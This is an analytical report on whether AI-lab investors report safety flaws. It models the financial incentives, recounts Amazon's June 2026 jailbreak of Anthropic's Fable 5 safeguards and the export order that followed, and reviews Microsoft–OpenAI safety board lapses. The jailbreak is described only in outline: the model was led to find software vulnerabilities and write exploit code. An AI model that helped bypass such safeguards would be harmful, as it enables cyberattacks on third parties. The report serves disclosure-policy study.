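With a 1% stake, the investor's share of the fall in value is $0.09 billion. After accounting for lost cloud profit and the gain to its own models, the investor is $0.01 billion better off if it reports, even if there is no chance of an attack. Below the break-even stake of about 1.1%, the investor makes money by publicising a harmless flaw, and it has a reason to exaggerate the flaw if that would bring it more customers. A large stake instead gives the investor a reason to stay silent.

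The calculation also leaves out losses to everyone else. Suppose the attack would do $200 billion of damage in total, including the investor's $20 billion. At a 3% chance of attack, the investor saves an expected $0.2 billion by staying silent, while other people face an expected loss of $5.4 billion.

### Telling only the lab

The investor could also tell only the lab. Suppose this costs almost nothing, because the news stays private, and the lab fixes the flaw 90% of the time. Or the investor could tell a government. Suppose officials get the flaw fixed 99% of the time, but the matter becomes public half the time, with the same costs and gains as a public report. The table shows the investor's expected result for a flaw with a 10% chance of leading to an attack.

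| Whom the investor tells | With a 10% stake | With a 1% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Loses $2.0bn | Loses $2.0bn |
| Only the lab | Loses $0.2bn | Loses $0.2bn |
| A government | Loses $0.42bn | Loses $0.015bn |
| The public | Loses $0.8bn | Gains $0.01bn |

For the investor with a 10% stake, telling only the lab is much the cheapest choice. A public report would cost less only if the chance of an attack were above 40%. That threshold would drop to 8% if the lab fixed only half of the flaws it heard about. The investor with a 1% stake does best by reporting publicly, however small the danger, because a private report brings no new customers to the investor's own models.

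A lot therefore depends on whether the lab acts on private reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for receiving them. Some vendors that did have one excluded content safety problems because they considered the potential for abuse inherent to the product. A large shareholder can reach the lab's security team without a formal channel, but a lab that regards a jailbreak as an ordinary limitation of its product won't hurry to fix it, even if the shareholder reports it.

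Reporting a safety problem publicly can put pressure on a lab that a private message would not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' securities filings, cites research finding that US mining injuries became less common after companies had to include their safety records in their reports to investors. It also cites a case in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The mining companies were reporting their own records and the AI audit came from an outsider, so neither case shows how a lab would respond to disclosure by a part-owner that also sells a competing model.

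### Whether to look at all

An investor can avoid having to decide whether to report a flaw by not testing for one. Suppose a round of tests has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in the table. If the investor with a 10% stake can tell the lab privately, finding the flaw cuts its expected loss from $2.0 billion to $0.2 billion, so the tests are worth up to $90 million to it. If it must publish everything it finds, they are worth $60 million. When a flaw has only a 3% chance of leading to an attack, an investor that must publish is worse off if it finds the flaw, so a company that expected to find mostly such flaws would do better not to test.

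Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed the same effect for companies that sell risky products. In their model, a company can pay to learn h, the average harm its product does. Its profit, π(h), falls as h rises, because buyers who know of a danger buy less or pay less. If the law requires disclosure, a company that investigates earns π(h), and a company that doesn't investigate earns π(E(h)), the profit it makes when buyers assume an average level of harm. Investigating is therefore worth E(π(h)) − π(E(h)).

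If disclosure is voluntary, a company that finds bad news can keep it to itself. Its silence will make buyers only somewhat suspicious, because they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never investigated. Being able to stay silent makes investigation more valuable to companies, so they do more of it. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more.

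Polinsky and Shavell's model fits a cloud investor imperfectly because only buyers are harmed in it, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that helped the attacker. Hiding bad news therefore does more harm to society, which strengthens the case for a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell also note that if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies investigate, it should require disclosure too, because companies could no longer avoid the duty by not investigating. For AI, that would mean requiring the tests as well as the reports.

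The case for requiring an investor to disclose a problem also depends on whether it is buying or selling. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know, but that buyers may not look for useful information unless they can keep it to themselves. A cloud investor is a seller when it offers the lab's model to its customers and a buyer when it puts more money into the lab. Shavell's argument would support a duty to warn cloud customers more readily than a duty to share everything the investor learned while deciding whether to buy shares.

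### How well the numbers hold up

The most important figure in the example is the 1% fall in value, and the evidence for it comes from ordinary software. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* used an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average, or roughly $0.86 billion, when someone reported a flaw in their software. An analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* put the average fall at 4%, but found that prices recovered within a month and that 40% of companies saw no effect.

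The investor with a 10% stake should report once the chance of an attack exceeds 2.2% if the lasting fall in the share price is 0.6%, or 17.5% if it is 4%. If the price recovers within a month, an investor that isn't selling loses almost nothing on its shares, and the gain to its own models is enough to make reporting profitable immediately. A brief fall should therefore matter little to Amazon and Google while the lock-up on their Anthropic shares lasts. Neither estimate covers a government order that takes a model offline, which could do more lasting damage than a typical software flaw.

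The threshold also depends on the lab's value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting all potential shares, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that value, the threshold for a 10% holder would be about 8% if nothing else in the example changed. A 1% effect on the share price would still be hard to detect, since Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the opening and the close that day, amid wider caution about AI stocks.

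The loss from an attack would also grow with the stake. Suppose an attack cuts the lab's value by 10%, so that $9 billion of the investor's $20 billion loss comes from its shares and $11 billion from elsewhere. An investor that owned half the lab would then lose $4.4 billion by reporting and $56 billion in an attack, which gives a threshold of about 8%. The threshold keeps rising with the stake but never reaches 10%, so a larger stake weakens the incentive to report only up to a point.

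The $0.1 billion of lost cloud profit is plausible for a short outage. Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, including the cloud providers, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That increase is more than $100 million a week across all partners. But customers who lose one model often move to another on the same platform. *Investor and Informant* (aicentral) pointed out that the government's June order did not affect competing models on Bedrock, so Amazon could still earn money from customers who switched.

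Staying silent also protects the investor less if someone else is likely to find the flaw. If there is a 50% chance that another researcher will publish it, with the same effects on the investor, then the investor faces half the expected cost of reporting even if it stays silent, and the threshold falls from 4% to 2%.

A bigger difficulty is that a real investor, unlike the one in the example, does not know the chance of an attack. In June 2026, specialists disagreed about what Amazon had found. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, an Italian report, Anthropic said that the method had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, while the head of the security company Luta Security denied that it was a jailbreak. If honest estimates of the danger range from 1% to 10%, a threshold of 4% falls inside that range, so whoever picks the estimate effectively makes the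 decision. The company's interests can affect that choice without anyone lying, if its staff find the convenient estimate a little more persuasive.

### Who inside the company decides

In a company the size of Amazon or Google, different teams see different parts of this calculation. In the example, the investment arm sees a loss of $0.9 billion, the cloud sales team sees a loss of $0.1 billion, and the team that sells the company's own models sees a gain of $0.2 billion. The $20 billion would be a loss to the whole company, possibly years later, so there may be no team clearly responsible for it until an attack happens. Security staff are the most likely to argue for a report, because finding flaws is their job and other specialists judge them by it. The company's decision may depend on which of these people reaches the chief executive first.

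Fear of legal liability can also discourage reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, argues that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Even a private message to the lab creates a record that the cloud investor knew about the flaw. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report in good faith, because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

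A legal duty to report may not be enough without such protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting systems may work better when reporters benefit from raising the problem, or when the systems offer safe harbours or other incentives. In the example, the investor with a 10% stake benefits from a public report only when the chance of an attack is above 4%.

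The chief executive also has to consider the company's reputation and its relations with government. Cloud providers sell to public agencies and want officials to trust them. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying in June that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". In the example, an early warning that earned $0.8 billion worth of goodwill would cancel the whole cost of reporting. If officials later learned that the company had known of a flaw and said nothing, the damage could be much greater than that. Nobody can estimate either amount with much confidence, so a chief executive could use them to justify almost any decision.

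### Does investor oversight make models safer?

There is a good argument that a cloud investor gains by finding and reporting safety problems. Testing is expensive, and most shareholders own too little of a lab to pay for it. Suppose a $5 million test programme would add $200 million to the lab's expected value by finding flaws early. A shareholder with 0.001% of the lab would gain only $2,000 and would never pay for the programme, whereas a cloud investor with 10% would gain $20 million. The cloud investor also has engineers who know how the model runs and contacts at the lab who will respond. As a major supplier, it can press for a repair when an outside researcher might get only an automatic reply.

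Hosting the model gives the investor another reason to care about its safety. *AI安全还是商业背刺？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, considered whether Amazon had betrayed a business partner in June. It found it more reasonable to think that Amazon feared the cost of defending its own cloud if hackers used the model for attacks. The commentary offers no inside evidence about Amazon's motives, but a cloud provider does have this interest, because it runs the computers that many attackers would target and would bear some of the damage even if it owned no shares in the lab.

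A large stake in a lab gives a cloud investor good reason to find safety problems and get them fixed quietly, especially if the lab cooperates. The public most needs to hear about a problem when the lab refuses to fix it, but the investor then stands to lose money on its stake by telling anyone else.

Critics can reply that outsiders can't tell a sound warning from a self-serving one. The investor's finances could help them, but only if they know the figures. A report that costs the investor $0.8 billion is good evidence that it takes the danger seriously, because it would not pay that much to publicise a trivial flaw. Outsiders can often find the size of the stake in public filings, but they can't see how much the investor expects its own models to gain. If that gain were $1.2 billion instead of $0.2 billion, the investor with a 10% stake would profit by $0.2 billion from reporting a harmless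 flaw, and its report would look the same from outside.

People drew opposite conclusions from Amazon's ties to Anthropic in June. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, vouched for the warning, saying it came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. The Next Web saw a new competitive weapon in a cloud provider's ability to trigger government action against a company it had invested in. Neither view shows how serious the flaw was. Establishing that requires tests by someone with no stake in the result, and until those are done, a lab can dismiss even a correct warning as a rival's manoeuvre.

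## What happened after Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards?

Amazon's finances don't show whether its warning was sound, so it helps to know whom the company told, in what order, and how each responded. Much of the public account comes from unnamed people at Amazon, at Anthropic and in the government, all of whom had reasons to make their own side look sensible.

### From release to warning

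When Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, it warned that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that Anthropic's documentation for the model described a jailbreak that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found. AISI needed hours to make it work in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered AISI's narrower.

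A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified government officials of the upcoming release several times and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within two days of its release. They found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

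Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune three days earlier, had found it unclear when Amazon first made contact. Herrera and Nolan's account has some indirect support. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, wrote in its *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately sent her the research paper for an opinion, and that nobody had expected an export order. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so the paper most likely came from Amazon. However, The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), called it the White House's report.

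On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up the bypass, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted cyberattacks could damage the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and described the jailbreak, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. Amazon also called officials that night to share the written report, according to Axios.

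At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them or report what they said. Hayum wrote that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, mentioned another researcher who claimed to have done so. If others found jailbreaks independently, Amazon's finding would be less decisive than the headlines suggested. But Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the other callers may have shared concerns rather than evidence.

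### Friday 12 June

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gathered top White House officials in response to the calls, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Anthropic published its own account that night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The table lists the day's events in order, in US Eastern time.

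| Time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success | An official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export control order arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

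The Decoder reports that the 90-minute limit came with the order. The sequence in the table is more likely, because it comes from the original report and the models stayed online for more than four hours after the order arrived.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic's source said the 1 p.m. caller gave no details of the threat, and a source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that nobody in government had previously called the export of Fable 5 a national security threat. The official's account of hours of talks early Friday suggests that Anthropic at least knew by then that the government was unhappy. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed the company to withdraw the model without explaining much.

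The next day, David Sacks publicly gave the government's version in a post quoted in Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. He wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic doesn't dispute that it kept the model available until the order came. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

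Anthropic had less choice than Sacks's description suggests. It eventually fixed the bypass by training a new classifier, but it is hard to see how anyone could have trained and tested one in 90 minutes. On Friday afternoon, the only quick way to comply was to withdraw the model. Anthropic could have paused access for a few days while it investigated, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The same source complained of a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of the release. The Decoder noted that Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the review process under the president's executive order of 2 June was in place.

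Politics probably contributed too. Anthropic had earlier refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. But Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved his department right to have dropped Anthropic (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

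According to an unnamed Axios source cited by Kahn, the administration regarded Moussouris, the outside reviewer Anthropic chose, as a "radical Democrat", and her involvement might have helped bring on the order. Chris Krebs, a former official whom President Trump had fired in his first term, then vouched for her analysis. If the source is right, officials were judging a technical opinion partly by the reviewer's politics.

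### Why everyone lost access

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any user abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere. It did not require the company to switch anything off. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed approval to give Fable 5 to a French engineer in Chicago, just as it did for a customer in Paris.

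The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into their own software through an API, a connection between programs. A deemed export could occur whenever a customer's foreign employees used such software, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic would have needed to know who worked for its customers. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including people who worked on the models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its others, such as Opus 4.8, running.

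The Commerce Department's order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* described it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific product. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for models that people use through an API, and because courts have treated published code as protected speech. The government lifted the controls before any court tested this argument.

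Members of Congress asked about the order in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). According to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, he also said that the restrictions rested on national security concerns. His answers don't show who, if anyone, checked Amazon's finding before Lutnick acted. CAISI, which is part of the same department, could have checked it, but there is no public evidence that it or any other agency had reproduced the bypass by Friday evening.

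### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks had written that the administration thought the problem "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security specialists consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

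Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei moved to a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

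Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were a small group of approved organisations, and the government was willing to rely on knowing who they were. Fable 5 was for the public, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards that Amazon had got around.

Lutnick lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. He wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic said that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible, so those companies' cloud customers may have waited a little longer.

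Neither side has published a full list of what Anthropic had to do. Anthropic trained the new classifier and promised the government earlier access to its models, staff for joint research, and computing capacity for tests. The government may have required all or only some of this. Bove described the result as an uneasy truce.

The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

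Anthropic later had to describe the outage to prospective shareholders in its draft prospectus. It warned that similar government actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation whatever their outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters' summary of the warning covers the government's actions but doesn't mention Amazon's part.

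### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody denies that Fable 5 produced what Amazon's researchers said it did. The disagreement is about how much that would help an attacker.

Anthropic's main evidence is a retest it described when it brought the model back. It reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It then tried to reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit with eight models, and all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If the retest is right, an attacker who used the bypass to get this particular output from Fable 5 gained nothing they couldn't get from other models.

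Anthropic also explained that it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore unlock some blocked requests without unlocking dangerous ones. Anthropic said Amazon's method was an example, because it had unlocked only routine defensive work.

Anthropic had a strong financial interest in that conclusion. Its best model was off the market, and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. It has not published the report, its own test materials, or how often each model succeeded. The success rates matter because a model that finds a vulnerability every time would be much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty attempts, yet both could count as able to find it.

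Anthropic's retest also did not match the government's concern. It covered the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On that view, the question is what else the same method could get out of a model as capable as Mythos. Haiku 4.5's ability to reproduce an easy example does not answer this. A better test would use the method on difficult software in which weaker models find nothing, and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not describe a test of this kind.

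Amazon may have some of the relevant data. Moussouris wrote that its researchers had given their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, though she did not say which version of Mythos. Amazon therefore seems to have used its early access to compare the models. The test software contained publicly known flaws and others that the researchers had planted. It is easier to check whether a model has found known flaws than new ones, but finding them is weaker evidence that it could find unknown ones.

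Moussouris is the only named outside expert known to have read the report. In her view, the model had worked as intended. The researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day, and part of the process was manual. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her. Her account is the best outside evidence that the finding was minor, but it is one person's reading of a report, and she does not describe running the tests herself.

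About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised it, and the signatories included people from Google and Nvidia. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away would hurt defenders. Their experience is good evidence of what other models can do. But Moussouris acknowledged that the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter does not independently assess how serious the report's findings were.

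Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reported 99.9%, but Anthropic's announcement does not support such a precise figure. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong on the first point, at least for the technique in the form Amazon reported, and right on the second.

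Whether the new classifier made anyone safer is less clear. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user may get much the same help unless that model's safeguards also block the request. The classifier would then matter mainly for tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, and there is no public evidence that the bypass worked on those.

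CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards could help settle the matter. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, testers in Lutnick's department thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led him to restrict the model. But CAISI doesn't appear to have published an assessment, so the only account of its view comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

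Based on the public evidence, the finding was probably minor. Anthropic's retest and Moussouris's reading both support this conclusion, and neither Amazon nor the government has published technical evidence against them. It is still unknown how much the method could have achieved on harder targets.

### What is still unknown

It is unclear whether the government asked Amazon to test the model. A source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that officials had asked the company for feedback on it, as Nolan reported. That is hard to reconcile with the story of a remark on a call about something else, but officials could have asked earlier, or asked different people at Amazon. Amazon's spokesperson would not share details of its discussions with governments, and the company did not confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic's models. It also would not confirm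 the tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. There is little doubt that the tests took place, because Anthropic has since attributed the report to Amazon's researchers by name and says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon's help.

No one outside Amazon knows whether Jassy expected his warning to lead to an export order. Herrera and Nolan thought he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration. He could have expected trouble for Anthropic but not an export order, which the government had never used on an AI model.

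Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. Good evidence of an attack would largely explain the officials' hurry, but it would be odd for them not to tell Anthropic, whose logs could help confirm the attack.

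This suspicion is separate from an earlier dispute over a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had given the company access to Mythos, and the administration suspected the company of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that, some weeks before the June order, Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied links to China.

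Amazon's report does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers described the danger accurately, whether they recommended any action, or how their wording compared with what Jassy told Bessent.

### Why did Amazon go to the government?

The most charitable explanation is that Amazon was worried. Its researchers had found a way around safeguards that Anthropic considered necessary, on a model closely related to one Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Amazon's cloud customers were among the likely victims of any attack. Telling Anthropic first, if it did, is what a worried company would do, and so is warning officials about every lab's models rather than just one. But nearly all of this comes from people familiar with Amazon, who can be expected to describe Jassy's motives kindly.

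Even if Amazon was sincerely worried, it may have misjudged the situation. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode and a signatory of the open letter, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the flaw. Anthropic had at most two days to do so between the model's release and Jassy's calls. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic had refused Amazon a fix in that time, or that an attack was imminent. Concern for customers explains why Amazon would tell Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the matter had to reach the Treasury secretary by Thursday.

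Amazon's relations with the government explain that step better. If officials had already asked for feedback on Fable 5, keeping quiet about a jailbreak would have been risky for Amazon, especially if someone else then reported it. The sources close to Amazon also say that White House officials suggested Jassy speak to Bessent. No document confirms this explanation, but it fits the reported sequence of events well and holds even if Jassy did not want the model withdrawn.

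Some analysts suspected that rivalry played a part. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud industry, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group said that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models, so a setback for the leader wouldn't hurt it much. Both argued from Amazon's position in the market, and neither offered evidence of what anyone at Amazon intended.

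Amazon also had a lot to lose if Anthropic suffered, because Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter and was preparing to sell shares. Amazon complained about all the leading labs, including OpenAI, in which it had also invested, and that would have been strange in a campaign against a rival. After the order, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations, helped Anthropic review the evidence and worked with it to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. That behaviour seems inconsistent with a plan to keep Fable 5 off the market, although Amazon might have acted the same way if the order had gone further than it wanted.

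That potential loss is evidence of Amazon's sincerity only if Jassy foresaw it. If he expected officials to call Anthropic quietly, he would have thought Amazon risked almost nothing by giving the warning, so the warning is weak evidence of how dangerous Amazon's researchers thought the bypass was.

Chance played some part, since Jassy's call with the White House was already scheduled. But he chose to raise the bypass, and the officials who heard him were ready to act. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. At least five other companies also called that night and the next morning, so the government might have restricted the model even if Amazon had told only Anthropic.

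Concern about security and a wish to stay on good terms with officials explain most of what Amazon reportedly did. Rivalry isn't needed to explain any of it, but the evidence can't rule it out, because different people at Amazon may have had different reasons for wanting the warning sent. Amazon could clear up part of this by publishing the report and disclosing when it sent the report to Anthropic.

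## How have Microsoft and OpenAI handled safety problems between them?

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 became public within days because the government acted on it. The known safety problems between Microsoft and OpenAI came out more slowly, through former employees, an engineer's open letters and a lawsuit. They date from 2022 to 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now, and none is known to have caused serious harm. In June 2026 nobody doubted that Anthropic was responsible for fixing Fable 5's safeguards, though people disagreed about how urgent the flaw was. Between Microsoft and OpenAI, it was often unclear whose job it was to stop a launch, inform the directors or deal with a complaint.

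### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the UK government, which was collecting AI companies' safety policies before an international summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably meant building it into a product such as Bing. The reviewers' work included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and wrote that the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

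A joint board makes sense for this kind of partnership because Microsoft had its own products and launch dates, while OpenAI knew more about how its models misbehaved. If both had to approve a launch, neither could later claim to have relied on the other. But both companies stood to earn money from the launch, and the board had no known outside members.

Neither company seems to have published the names of the board's members, how many came from each side, or what happened when they disagreed. Outsiders can't tell whether either company's members could block the other from releasing a product or model.

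It is also unclear whether the board still exists. The companies did not mention it when they announced changes to their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, though those announcements were mostly about commercial terms. If it does, it probably covers a smaller part of what each company sells than it did in 2023, because OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider and Microsoft also sells Claude and its own models.

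### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The safety board had not reviewed the test.

The public learned of this in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April. He told The New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down, citing the India test as an example. He said the joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing to more people.

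Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied the story, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He withdrew the denial after the article appeared. The updated article, which JL (2024) reposted on a blog, quotes him as saying that Bing had run a "small flight", Microsoft's term for a limited trial on real users, with results from the early model. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said that the board had approved it later.

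The denial had already influenced how others read the story. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the India test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and noted that Microsoft denied it. Shaw said he had corrected himself "after more research", so the mistake may have been honest. If so, Microsoft's spokesman could not easily find out which model the company had shown its users two years earlier.

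Microsoft confirmed the most important facts, that it used the model and that there was no prior review. Kokotajlo, who was partly repeating what others had told him, is still the main source for the rest, including the claim that the safety board learned of the test from complaints and then let the rollout continue.

Microsoft may have thought that a small trial did not count as a deployment. The companies' rules at the time aren't public, and Shaw described the body that reviewed Bing in early 2023 as a "predecessor" of the safety board, so the arrangements may have been looser in 2022. However, a later approval could not protect people who had already used an unreviewed model. It is also harder to reject a product that is already running than one that has not launched.

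### What OpenAI's directors knew

At the time, a non-profit board of directors oversaw OpenAI. This board was separate from the joint safety board, and its members seem to have relied on Sam Altman, the chief executive, to tell them what the safety board had decided.

One independent director learned of the India test from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Altman had not told the directors about the missing approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to the same summary, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

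These accounts come from insiders, and some of the best informed had voted to dismiss Altman, so they had reason to remember his conduct unfavourably. But Microsoft has confirmed the central fact about India.

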